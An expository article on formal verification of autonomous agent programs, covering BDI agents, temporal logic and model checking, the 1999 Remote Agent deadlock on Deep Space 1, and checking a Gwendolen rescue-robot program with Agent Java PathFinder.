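# Formal verification and assurance of autonomous agent programs

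## Agent programs and the ways to verify them

An agent program is software that perceives, decides and acts towards delegated goals without step-by-step human instruction. Researchers have written such programs for satellites, pilotless aircraft, cars, rescue robots and household assistants. Since the late 1990s, some researchers have also used formal verification to try to prove that these programs will make acceptable choices. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precisely stated property. Researchers usually put the high-level choices in a separate component, the decision layer, and write it as explicit symbolic rules, while a control system handles continuous tasks such as turning wheels or firing thrusters. People can read these rules, and a computer can search through their possible consequences.

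*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) gives two main reasons for delegating decisions to a machine. The machine may work where people cannot control it directly, as a space probe does, or events may be too fast or too complex for a human operator, as in collision avoidance between pilotless aircraft. In both situations nobody can review each choice before it takes effect, so much of the checking has to happen before the machine is deployed.

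### The belief-desire-intention model

Many of these programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, which the philosopher Michael Bratman proposed in 1987 as an account of how people reason about what to do. A long line of programming languages followed, starting with Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System in the same year (Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues, *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, 2020). In software, all three are data. Beliefs are entries in a store of facts, which may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are goals. Intentions are plans the agent has committed to and may have partly carried out.

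The agent runs in a cycle. It takes in percepts, which are pieces of information from its sensors, and updates its beliefs. It then searches a library of plans that a programmer wrote in advance for those that respond to what has just happened. It discards any whose conditions do not match its current beliefs, selects one of the rest and acts on it.

Winikoff and Cranefield (2014), in *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, illustrate this with an agent whose goal is to go home. Its train plan is usable if a train is imminent, its cycling plan if it has a bicycle and the weather is dry, and its bus plan always. Suppose the agent walks to the station and finds the trains delayed. The train plan fails, and the agent looks for another that suits the current situation. If it is raining, it takes the bus. If it then finds that the buses are on strike but the rain has stopped, it may cycle.

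Gwendolen is a BDI language that Dennis and her colleagues use in much of their verification work, and it is still current: *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it because a checker can examine the very code that the agent will run. A Gwendolen plan has the form `trigger : guard ← body`. Here is one for a robot that searches rubble for a survivor:

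`+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } ← +found`

This plan means that when the agent acquires the goal *leave* and believes that it and a human are both at square (X,Y), it adds the belief *found*. The plus sign means "add", the exclamation mark denotes a goal, and B stands for "believes". The capital letters X and Y are variables, which take whatever values make the beliefs match. The guard checks only the belief store, so the plan still runs if a faulty sensor reports a human where there is none.

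### Why testing falls short

Winikoff and Cranefield measured how hard BDI programs are to test by counting the paths through them, since testing every path takes at least one test per path. For example, a goal might have two plans, *a* and *b*, each consisting of a single action. An agent that never retried could succeed in two ways, but one that retries can succeed in four: *a* works, *b* works, *a* fails and then *b* works, or *b* fails and then *a* works. It can also fail in two ways.

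Nesting makes this grow very fast. If every goal has $j$ plans, every plan above the lowest level has $k$ subgoals, and there are $d$ levels of goals, then the number of successful paths without retries is

$$j^{(k^d-1)/(k-1)}$$

For $j = k = 2$ and $d = 3$, a program has 21 goals, 42 plans and $2^7 = 128$ successful paths. If the agent can try another plan after a failure, there are 6,332,669,231,104 successful paths and roughly 18 trillion unsuccessful ones.

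Removing the retries would be a poor remedy, because they make the agent robust. Winikoff and Cranefield calculated that in a somewhat larger program ($j = k = d = 3$) whose actions each fail 5% of the time, the main goal fails in 72% of runs without retries and 0.81% with them.

They call their analysis somewhat pessimistic. Real programs branch less evenly, and an industrial workflow application they examined had fewer paths, though still a great many. Covering every path is also a more demanding standard than the usual minimum of covering every branch. But a few tens of thousands of tests cover almost none of the trillions of paths, and the untested paths include most of the rare failures.

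These counts are also for an agent that does one thing at a time. Two concurrent activities of $l$ steps each can interleave in $(2l)!/(l!)^2$ orders, or 184,756 when $l = 10$. A fault may appear in only a few of those orders, and a tester has little control over which one occurs.

### Stating what should hold

Verification needs an exact statement of the requirement, which researchers usually write in temporal logic. Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, chiefly □ ("always") and ◇ ("eventually"). A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, □¬collision means that no collision occurs at any moment of any run. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* gives the example of a robot that will eventually believe it has reached its goal location,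 which one can write as ◇B at_goal.

Verifiers generally want both safety and liveness properties, because a robot that never moves satisfies many safety properties. The two kinds are also refuted differently. A finite run that ends in a collision is enough to refute □¬collision, but no finite run refutes ◇B at_goal, since the robot might still get there later. Refuting ◇B at_goal requires an endless run in which B at_goal never holds. If a system with finitely many states has such a run, it has one that eventually repeats a loop forever.

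### Model checking in miniature

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a property. For example, a toy robot can be modelled with three on/off variables, which record whether a person is in its way, whether it believes so, and whether its motor is on. At each step, the robot reads its sensor, sets its belief to match the reading, and switches the motor on if it believes the way is clear and off otherwise. The person may arrive, stay or leave during the same step. All three variables are initially off.

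| State | Person in the way | Robot believes so | Motor on | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | no | no | no | 2, 3 |
| 2 | no | no | yes | 2, 3 |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | 4, 5 |
| 4 | no | yes | no | 2, 3 |
| 5 | yes | yes | no | 4, 5 |

Three variables allow eight combinations, but the robot can reach only these five. The property "the motor is never on while the robot believes a person is in the way" is written □¬(believes ∧ motor). No row of the table has "yes" in both columns, so the property holds in every run, however long.

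The property "the motor is never on while a person is in the way", □¬(person ∧ motor), fails. The counterexample is the path from state 1 to state 3, where the robot reads "clear" and starts its motor in the same step that a person walks in. The robot reasoned correctly from its beliefs, but those beliefs were one step out of date.

A liveness property can fail here too. The property □◇motor, "the motor comes on infinitely often", fails on the path 1, 3, 5, 5, 5, …, in which the person never leaves. It holds if we assume that the way is clear infinitely often, but the proof then depends on that assumption about people.

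A real checker does the same thing in a more general way. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) gives the standard definition, in which a model $M$ consists of a finite set of states, its starting states, the transitions between states, and labels for the facts true in each state. The checker determines whether $M$ satisfies a formula $\varphi$, written $M \models \varphi$. It translates the negation of $\varphi$ into a small automaton that accepts exactly the runs violating $\varphi$, then combines this automaton with the model and searches for a run that both allow. Any such run is a counterexample, and if there is none, the property holds. Program model checking searches the executable program itself, so nobody has to write a separate model of the agent.

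### State explosion

Each additional on/off variable doubles the number of possible combinations, and this exponential growth is called state explosion. Sensors cause much of it. With $n$ independent yes/no inputs there are $2^n$ combinations at every step, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and more than a billion for thirty. Over five steps, ten inputs can produce $2^{50}$ different histories, about a quadrillion.

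A model checker can cover more of a program's possible histories than a tester can, because it does not follow each one separately. When it reaches a state it has already visited, it stops following that route. The toy robot has infinitely many possible histories, yet five states and ten transitions cover them all. But the checker must still try every input combination from every state and record the states it has visited, and for large programs it runs out of time or memory. Dennis and colleagues report that checking the program itself is typically much slower than checking a model.

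One remedy is to leave detail out of the model. If the simplified model is an over-approximation, meaning that it allows every behaviour of the real system and possibly more, then any safety property proved of it also holds for the real system. However, the check may raise false alarms, which are counterexamples that could never occur in the real system. Another remedy is bounded model checking, which searches only up to a fixed limit, such as a number of steps. In 2014 Winikoff and Cranefield judged that model checking of agent implementations was still limited to quite small systems. Model checking of ordinary software now scales much further. In *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), language-model agents infer the specifications and plan the bounded runs, and a conventional solver does the checking. This combination has found confirmed defects in heavily tested libraries, but a run that finds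 no defects still covers only the behaviour within the bound.

### Other sources of assurance

Deductive verification derives the property from axioms and rules that describe the program, by hand or with a proof assistant. It does not need a finite set of states, so a single proof can cover a grid of any size or a number of any magnitude. However, it takes skilled people a lot of time. When a proof attempt gets stuck, its author is left unsure whether the property is false or the proof needs another idea, whereas a model checker that finds a violation returns a counterexample.

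Both methods establish facts about a formal description, which may be wrong. In *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) identify the "last link", the step from a formal model to program code, as a weak point that researchers often leave unclear. Program model checking avoids this step for the agent's own code, but it still relies on an environment model, which describes what the world may do to the agent.

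Simulation testing can include much of what the proofs leave out, such as physics, noisy sensors and the control system, all running together. Engineers judge whether they have tested enough by measuring coverage, which is how much of the code, requirements or situations the tests have exercised. However high the coverage, tests can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, as Dijkstra remarked in 1969. The simulator is also a model and has its own errors.

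A runtime monitor watches the running system and reports violations of a stated property. It works on the real machine in its real surroundings and can watch the outputs of components that nobody knows how to analyse. It covers only the runs that happen, and a report may come too late to prevent harm. It also cannot refute a property like ◇B at_goal, however long it watches, unless someone adds a deadline.

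An assurance case adds what none of this provides, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Regulators may ask for one before certification. An assurance case can combine a proof, test results and a monitoring plan to address the same hazard. It produces no evidence itself, and its reasoning can have a gap even when every piece of evidence is sound. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) treat how to combine the evidence as an open question in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, the report of a workshop of thirty specialists. They ask whether different techniques give different levels of confidence, and whether two techniques applied to one system verify the same property.

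### How the field divides its effort

Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, narrowed 20,764 search results to 181 papers from 2007 to 2024 that apply formal methods to autonomous machines with a physical body. Their counts overlap, because one paper may use several methods.

| Approach | Papers | Share of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Model checking | 130 | 72% |
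| Runtime verification (monitors) | 24 | 13% |
| Theorem proving (deduction) | 18 | 10% |
| Synthesis of plans from a specification | 17 | 9% |
| Synthesis of controllers from a specification | 15 | 8% |
| Formal specification only | 6 | 3% |
| Combinations of different formal methods | 31 | 17% |

Model checking probably leads partly because it is easy to understand. Luckcuck and colleagues, who found the same pattern in 2019, suggest that engineers can explain it to people with no background in formal methods, whereas theorem provers need expert users. Monitoring has grown substantially since 2013, and combinations are up from 13% in the earlier survey. However, Azaiez and colleagues named model checking, runtime verification and theorem proving in their search terms, and they warn that this may have inflated the ranking of those three relative to methods they did not name.

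Only 31 of the 181 papers verify the kind of component that machine learning produces. The yearly number has been rising since 2018 but has never exceeded six.

Farrell and colleagues sort most of the difficulties into external and internal ones, following the 2019 survey. External challenges come from outside the machine: an unpredictable physical environment (the person who walks into the toy robot's path), black-box components, and the need for evidence that will satisfy the public and the certifying authorities. Internal challenges come from how engineers build the system, for instance as a team of robots or as a machine that reconfigures itself. They also include the choice between symbolic rules and a learned policy, which is a mapping from observations to actions obtained by training. According to the workshop, symbolic systems are often more transparent and easier to verify, while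 learned ones typically scale better.

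## NASA's Remote Agent and its deadlock in flight

In May 1999 the Remote Agent became the first artificially intelligent agent to control a NASA spacecraft, the probe Deep Space 1. NASA's Ames Research Center and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had written it in the programming language Lisp. Mission controllers sent it goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, instead of the usual timed list of commands, and it worked out the commands on board.

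Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner turned goals into a schedule. An executive carried out the schedule, running many tasks at once, and could try another method if one failed, much as a BDI agent does. A diagnosis system, Livingstone, compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of its components and suggested repairs. Two years before the flight, NASA researchers model-checked part of the executive and found an error of the same kind as the one that later stopped it in flight.

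### The 1997 check

The executive's tasks could conflict, for example if one needed the camera on while another tried to switch it off. To prevent this, a task had to lock a property, such as "camera on", in a shared table before bringing it about. A locked property could still stop being true, for instance if a device failed. A background process called the daemon therefore compared the lock table with a database of what was currently true on board, and interrupted any task that relied on a property that no longer held.

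In April and May 1997, a team at Ames modelled this mechanism for the model checker SPIN. Holzmann (1997), who developed SPIN at Bell Laboratories, traces it to tools of the early 1980s for checking communication protocols. Users write their models in Promela, a small language in which processes run side by side and communicate through shared variables and message channels. When more than one process could take the next step, SPIN tries each possibility. To save work, it skips orderings that differ from one it has already tried only in the order of steps that do not affect each other.

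*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* (Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of Promela. They kept the operations on the lock table, left out most other details and allowed only a few tasks and properties. They then checked that a task releases all its locks before it ends. They also checked that whenever a property breaks, every task relying on it is eventually stopped, which one can write as □(broken → ◇informed).

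The check exposed five errors. One violated the first requirement, three violated the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The lock-release error occurred because the programmers had protected a task's clean-up code against interruption, except for the release of the lock itself. A task interrupted at that moment would end with the lock still held. The developers acknowledged that testing would probably not have found these errors.

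Modelling took about 12 person-weeks and verification about one. A typical search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states in 0.5 to 20 seconds, using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory.

### How the daemon missed an event

The most relevant of the five errors involved the daemon, which slept when it had nothing to do until a signal woke it when the lock table or the database changed. Because a change might come while the daemon was busy, each signal also increased a counter. Before going to sleep, the daemon compared the counter with the value it had last recorded and ran its loop again if they differed.

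SPIN found an ordering that defeats this precaution. The counts below are only for illustration.

| Step | Daemon | Rest of the spacecraft | Counter | Daemon's record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares lock table and database, finds no conflict | | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Tests the counter, finds no change | | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | | A property breaks and a signal raises the counter | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | Goes to sleep | | 6 | 5 |

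The daemon misses the signal in step 3 because it is not yet asleep. By step 4 the test result is out of date, but the daemon sleeps without repeating the test. Tasks continue to rely on the broken property until some other event wakes the daemon.

The team fixed this by putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch to another process. An event can then no longer arrive between the test and the wait. If it arrives before the test, the counter has changed and the daemon repeats its loop. If it arrives once the daemon is asleep, the signal wakes the daemon.

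### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1 at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May 1999. By about 7 a.m. on Tuesday, its operators could see that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the executive had stopped carrying out its plan, although the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger. The team collected diagnostic information and ended the run, which had met about 70% of the experiment's objectives. By late afternoon they had found a missing critical section in the plan-execution code.

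Simplified, one of the two tasks involved looked like this:

```
repeat forever:
    if count = event1.counter:     (1) test
        wait for event1            (2) sleep
    count := event1.counter
    signal event2                  (3) wake the other task
```

If event 1 arrives between lines 1 and 2, the task misses it and goes to sleep. The other task will not send event 1 again until it receives event 2, which the sleeping task sends only at line 3. The two tasks therefore deadlock, each waiting for the other. Any later event could have woken the 1997 daemon, but here neither task could send one.

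The error had not appeared in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight testbed. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* notes that a scenario that has passed a test can fail the next time, because testers do not control the scheduling. A backup computer running the same software would not help much, since it would contain the same design error. Thousands of clean runs suggest that a failure is rare, but only under conditions like those of the tests, and nobody had anticipated the conditions that arose in flight.

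Testing before the flight found many bugs, but it was poorly suited to finding the deadlock. The most realistic testbeds contained spare flight hardware and ran no faster than real time, and on one of them the team could run only ten tests in four weeks. They ran most variations on less realistic simulators. Nayak and colleagues count over 800 bugs found and fixed in six months, while Havelund and colleagues give 100 to 200 over 18 months. On either count, testing found far more bugs than the model checker did.

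The engineers quickly wrote a patch, but the mission's managers declined to send it to the spacecraft because it had not been tested enough. They judged the deadlock unlikely to recur in a short run. On Friday the Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the error still in place and met the remaining objectives.

### The clean-room weekend

The model-checking group at Ames had offered to help, and on Friday morning the flight team gave them the executive's source code without saying where the error was. The group gave themselves until Monday to find it. Their only contact with the flight team that week was through a few emails. They knew from these that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process.

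One subgroup read the code and extracted about 700 lines that looked suspicious. On Saturday they gave these lines to a second subgroup, explaining the data structures but not their suspicions. By Sunday morning the second subgroup had built a small model, and the model checker found the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

The group wrote this model in Java. The effort that translation took in 1997 had persuaded them to automate it, and they had spent eight months on Java PathFinder, a translator from Java to Promela. (NASA later rebuilt it as a virtual machine that checks Java programs directly.) In *Practical Application of Model Checking in Software Verification*, Havelund and Skakkebeek had tried the translator on a Chinese chess server. It could not translate Lisp, so the group still had to rewrite the suspect code in Java by hand.

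The group also had to simplify the event's counter, which grows without limit and would have given SPIN infinitely many states. In the model, it counted 0, 1, 2 and then restarted at 0, but nobody had proved that this preserved the program's errors. The group later built a tool that removed the counters and kept only yes/no facts about them, such as whether the task's record equals the event's counter. Where those facts did not determine what would happen next, the tool made the checker try both answers. An automated logic tool justified the resulting over-approximation, although the user still had to choose which facts to keep.

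The weekend exercise is weaker evidence for model checking than it first appears, because members of both subgroups recognised the pattern from 1997 when they read the code. The checker then confirmed their suspicion. That was still useful, and with so little code to model, the abstraction took only about two hours.

### What the 1997 check could have prevented

A wider check in 1997 could not have caught the flight error, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the check had ended. Catching it would have required repeating the check on the new code, and nobody was assigned to do that. *Verification and validation of AI systems that control deep-space spacecraft* (Lowry, Havelund and Penix, 1997) describes research aimed at both the executive's core services and the task programs running on top of them. But the research was meant to evaluate the technique, and the Remote Agent's formal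 qualification for flight relied on conventional testing.

Even for the code it covered, the check was better at finding errors than at ruling them out. Every error found in the Promela model was also an error in the Lisp program. But the Lisp program could have had errors that the model lacked, because the team had simplified the program informally when building the model and may have removed errors along with the detail.

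A simpler precaution, searching all new code for a test followed by an unprotected wait, would have had a good chance of finding the fault before launch, because the reviewers in 1999 recognised the pattern by eye.

### Testing the planner

The planner could fail by producing a wrong plan or by not producing one in time. In *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*, Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) considered proving that the planner's model of the spacecraft met the requirements. They thought a proof might be possible for some requirements, but that the general problem was almost certainly undecidable, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case. They also could not test every possible input, because there were billions.

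The testers described the planner's input by 20 parameters, such as the plan's start time and the duration of turns, and picked a few values for each. One set of tests covered every pair of values at least once. This takes few cases because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Another set changed one value at a time from a case known to work, which made the cause of a failure easier to find. A program then checked each plan against requirements written in logic, and spacecraft engineers had reviewed English versions of those requirements. Running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks, almost all of it human effort.

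The one-value tests found 104 defects and the pair tests another 25. A further 64 were found by interface tests or by chance during development. One of those found by chance depended on three values: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next navigation pictures, and the length of the turn between them. The pair tests missed it because covering all pairs of values does not guarantee finding a defect that depends on three.

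The test plan was disrupted late, in March 1999, when the mission asked for a two-day scenario in place of the six-day one. The tighter schedule made the planner more likely to run out of time. The team identified 25 times at which the plan's structure would change and ran 88 cases around them. The tests exposed two more bugs and suggested that the planner would fail at about 0.5% of possible start times, so the team prepared a fallback procedure. The planner worked without fault in flight, but Smith and colleagues had no objective measure of its reliability because no coverage metric for planners existed.

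Researchers also tried model checking on planners. Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, translated the Remote Agent planner's models for UPPAAL, a model checker that handles durations as well as order. *Automated testing of planning models* (2009) describes a tool that converts a planner's input models to Promela, the input language of the SPIN model checker. On a model the size of a real mission's, SPIN could explore enough of the possible plans to conclude with high probability, but not prove, that none were unsafe.

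### Flight software since then

Model checking did not become routine in spacecraft engineering afterwards. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, surveyed autonomy software from the Remote Agent to the Perseverance rover and found that testing and human review made up most of the effort in every case. Most formal work consisted of static analysis, in which a tool scans code for common faults without running it. The Curiosity rover's team did use SPIN on critical concurrent code, but relied on world-class experts to do so. Chien attributes the limited use of formal methods to the effort of writing specifications, the difficulty of representing time, geometry and resources, the size of the searches and the shortage of expertise. For systems with learned components, *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026)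 reports that verification is still limited to small state spaces and short time horizons.

In *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft*, Humphrey and Muñoz (2024) applied SPIN to decision-making code in ICAROUS, a more recent NASA prototype that coordinates functions such as route-following and traffic avoidance. After take-off, the routine that starts the flight plan never ran, and developers had been starting it with extra code. Modeling the code showed that the routine was waiting for a status that no other code set. After that was fixed, the routine restarted over and over. Once that was fixed too, SPIN found that the landing routine could interrupt the flight-plan routine before it had cleaned up.

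Humphrey and Muñoz put the fixes into an experimental version of the real software, which passed 43 of 44 integration tests. The failed test involved the traffic monitor, which they had left out of the model. SPIN could verify that the aircraft reached its last two waypoints in order, but state explosion still kept it from finishing the same check for all the waypoints of a six-point flight plan, even with much more memory. This version of ICAROUS runs as a single thread, so the timing errors that SPIN is best at finding could not arise. Humphrey and Muñoz plan to model the multi-threaded version next.

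Other groups are studying how model checking scales and how to use it during missions. Chrszon, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Model checking of spacecraft operational designs*, compared how several algorithms perform on increasingly large versions of a design for switching a satellite between operating modes. Badger (2026), in *Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems*, describes plans for the Gateway lunar station's control software. The software's designers have written contracts that state what each component assumes and guarantees. They also intend to run a model checker during operations to find out how the spacecraft would respond to commands from the ground.

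## A rescue robot checked in its own source code

Model-checking the Remote Agent required rewriting parts of it by hand, and errors could disappear in the rewriting. Researchers working on BDI languages wanted the checker to search the agent program itself instead. Dennis and colleagues demonstrate their method on a short program for a robot that looks for survivors in rubble.

### Translating AgentSpeak

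The first tools still translated the agent program, but did so automatically. *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking* (Bordini, Fisher and colleagues) describes tools that turn programs in AgentSpeak, an influential BDI language, into either Promela for the SPIN model checker or Java for Java PathFinder. The tools also turn requirements about beliefs, desires and intentions into ordinary temporal logic. Because a model checker needs a finite set of states, programmers had to use AgentSpeak(F), a restricted version of the language.

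Promela has no built-in beliefs, plans or intentions, so the translator had to build them from Promela's variables and channels. Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, list three weaknesses of this approach: it checks an abstract version of the system instead of the real implementation, the translation is hard to understand, and the checking is inefficient. Supporting another BDI language also meant writing another translator, which Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, call tedious and error-prone.

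### Running the interpreter inside the checker

BDI programs normally run in an interpreter, a program that reads the agent's plans and carries them out. Many of these interpreters are written in Java, so they run on a virtual machine, which is software that executes compiled Java instructions. The rebuilt version of Java PathFinder is also a virtual machine, but unlike an ordinary one, it can save the state of a running program and return to it later to try a different continuation. Wherever the next step depends on a random choice or on which thread runs first, it tries every option.

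Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) checks an agent program by running the agent's interpreter on Java PathFinder, which explores everything the program could do.

To make this practical, programmers build the interpreter from a toolkit called the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL). It contains Java classes for beliefs, goals, plans and intentions, with ready-made rules for updating them. Dennis and colleagues took about a week to write an interpreter for the existing language SAAPL and two weeks for another, GOAL. They could then check a system whose agents used different languages.

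The rescue robot's language, Gwendolen, was a by-product of work on the toolkit. Dennis and Farwer wrote in *Gwendolen* that they did not intend the language for actual programming. Its interpreter runs the BDI cycle in a slightly different order, taking in percepts and messages only after the agent has carried out its next step.

A check then proceeds like this:

1. The interpreter runs the agent through one cycle.
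2. When the agent asks for percepts, a small Java program that stands in for the outside world picks them at random. Java PathFinder tries every possible pick in turn.
3. At the end of the cycle, the checker evaluates the facts that the property mentions, such as whether the agent has a certain belief. It uses them to advance the automaton for the negated property, which accepts only violating runs.
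4. If the automaton can no longer accept the run, the checker abandons this path. If the agent and the automaton together enter a loop that the automaton accepts, the checker reports a violation.
5. If the checker has met the same combined state before, it goes back to the last choice it has not fully explored. The programmers must mark data such as step counters as irrelevant, because otherwise every state would look new.

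Much of the saving comes from treating long stretches of the interpreter's work as single steps. *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*, by Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, compared AJPF with unmodified Java PathFinder on a program where one agent picks up an object. AJPF took 4 seconds and visited 11 states, while Java PathFinder took 7 minutes and visited 11,080. However, AJPF can miss a belief that the agent gains and loses within a single cycle, so users must avoid properties that depend on such short-lived beliefs.

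The result also depends on the interpreter. Nobody had proved that the AIL interpreter for GOAL follows the language's published definition, although Dennis and colleagues thought such a proof was feasible. A deployed agent may also run on a different interpreter. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster compare this to switching between C compilers and suggest using the AIL interpreter where certification matters.

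### What "believes" means to the checker

AJPF's property language adds five operators to temporal logic. In the table, *a* is an agent and *f* is a simple fact without variables, such as `at(0,1)`.

| Formula | When it is true |
|---|---|
| B(*a*, *f*) | The interpreter can derive *f* from what *a* believes |
| G(*a*, *f*) | *f* is one of *a*'s current goals |
| I(*a*, *f*) | *f* is one of *a*'s goals, and *a* has selected a plan that can achieve it |
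| A(*a*, *f*) | The last action that changed the environment was *f*, and *a* performed it |
| P(*f*) | *f* is a percept that holds in the environment, whether or not an agent has taken it in |

Users can combine these formulas with "not", "or" and the usual temporal operators, except "next". Dennis and colleagues left out "next" partly because it is not always clear what counts as the next step of a BDI program. Users also cannot put one operator inside another, so they cannot state that one agent believes that another believes something, or that an agent believes something will eventually happen.

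In AJPF, B covers only what the interpreter can derive, and the designers of each language decide how it does so. Logics of belief often describe an ideal reasoner instead, who believes everything that follows from its other beliefs. Under the earlier definition used by Bordini and colleagues, an agent believed a fact only if that fact was stored in its belief base. The 2011 definition also counts facts that the interpreter derives using rules written by the programmer.

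The rescue robot needs the later definition because it never stores the belief that the area is empty. Instead, it has a rule that the area is empty if there is no square that it does not believe to be empty. This rule relies on the difference between not believing something and believing the opposite. Before the robot checks a square, it believes neither that the square is empty nor that someone is there.

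### The robot on a 3 × 3 grid

The robot's goal is to reach a state in which it believes it can leave. Its main plans, slightly simplified, are below. In them, `~B` means "does not believe", a minus sign removes a belief, and `move_to` is an instruction to the motors.

```
+!leave : { ~B at(X1,Y1), B unchecked(X,Y) }
            ← +at(X,Y), move_to(X,Y)

+!leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
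            ← +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y), +at(X1,Y1), move_to(X1,Y1)

+!leave : { B at(X,Y), ~B human(X,Y), ~B unchecked(X1,Y1) }
            ← +empty(X,Y), -at(X,Y)

+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) }  ← +found

+!leave : { B area_empty }  ← +leave
```

The robot goes to an unchecked square. If it sees nobody, it marks the square as empty and moves to another. If it sees a human, it adds the belief *found*. Once it has marked every square as empty, it can derive *area_empty* and conclude that it can leave. Another plan sends the human's position to a second robot, which lifts rubble.

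Dennis and colleagues first checked that if the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty:

□(B can_leave ⇒ (B found ∨ B area_empty))

The program cannot determine whether the robot will see a human, so the environment model determines this instead. Each time the robot requests percepts, the model randomly returns either a sighting of a human or no sighting, and the checker explores both possibilities. The result does not depend on the robot's location or earlier percepts. In one branch the robot sees someone in the first square, and in another it sees someone who is gone the next time it looks.

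This is an over-approximation, since it includes many sequences of sightings that a real building would never produce. The checker has tried every sequence the real sensors could report, as long as each report is either "human" or "no human". The guarantee therefore holds even if the sensors are faulty, because it concerns only what the robot concludes from their reports. AJPF verified the property automatically.

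The property is fairly weak, since a robot that never believed it could leave would also satisfy it. In the published text, the belief is named `leave` in the program but `can_leave` in the property. This is probably a slip in the printed version, but if the files that Dennis and colleagues checked had the same mismatch, the property would hold trivially, because the robot would never have a belief named `can_leave`.

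They also verified that if the robot never believes it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. The property language has no way to say "every square", so they had to list all nine:

```
□¬B human  ⇒  ( ◇B at(0,0) ∧ ◇B at(0,1) ∧ ◇B at(0,2)
              ∧ ◇B at(1,0) ∧ ◇B at(1,1) ∧ ◇B at(1,2)
              ∧ ◇B at(2,0) ∧ ◇B at(2,1) ∧ ◇B at(2,2) )
```

The result for nine squares does not extend to larger grids, so a 10 × 10 grid would need a hundred such conditions and a new check. The conditions also refer only to squares the robot believes it has visited. In the code above, the robot adds `at(X1,Y1)` just before it tells the motors to move, so the belief is based on the instruction to move, not on sensing the new position. Whether the robot finds the human depends on further assumptions about its motors, its sensors and the human.

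Random percepts also limit what the checker can prove about the second robot, which keeps lifting rubble until its sensors report that the human is clear. In some branches the sensors never report this, so the checker cannot prove that the robot will eventually believe the human is free. Dennis and colleagues instead verified that if the robot believes there is a human at a certain position, it will eventually either intend to free the human or believe that the human is free.

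### The cost of checking the program itself

The 2011 paper compares three ways of checking the same property on a program for two robots that collect and burn garbage on a 5 × 5 grid. The figures for the two older methods come from earlier work.

| Method | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpeak translated into Promela, checked in SPIN | 333,413 | 65 seconds |
| AgentSpeak translated into Java, checked in Java PathFinder | 236,946 | 18 hours |
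| Gwendolen program checked in AJPF | 23,655 | 9 hours |

AJPF visited far fewer states than SPIN but took about 500 times as long. It spent about 1.4 seconds on each state, compared with 0.2 milliseconds for SPIN, because it has to run a large part of the interpreter between states, on a slow virtual machine. Java PathFinder itself changed between the two experiments that used it, which may account for some of the drop from 18 hours to 9.

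Larger programs make this worse. Dennis and colleagues also checked simple auctions and a task-sharing protocol, in which a manager offers jobs to other agents. In both, the number of states grew exponentially as they added agents. The number of states the checker visited also varied with the property being checked, from 79 to 294 when three agents bid for one job.

### Exporting the state graph

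As AJPF explores a program, it builds a graph of the states it has reached and the transitions between them. Following an earlier tool for the agent language Brahms, Dennis and colleagues modified AJPF to save this graph in a form that other model checkers can read. In this two-stage method, AJPF runs the agent program and another tool checks the property.

They tested this on a program that assigns positions to four satellites, using six increasingly complex properties. The table shows three of them.

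| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF building the graph | SPIN checking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 (most complex) | failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

For a single property, exporting the graph saves almost no time, because building it takes nearly all the effort. AJPF failed on the sixth property because it ran out of stack memory while building the automaton, but SPIN handled the formula without difficulty.

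The method saves time when checking several properties of the same program. The graph for the sixth property records all the facts that the other five mention, so one export should be enough for all six. On these figures, checking all six would take about 23 minutes, whereas AJPF alone needed 80 minutes for the first five.

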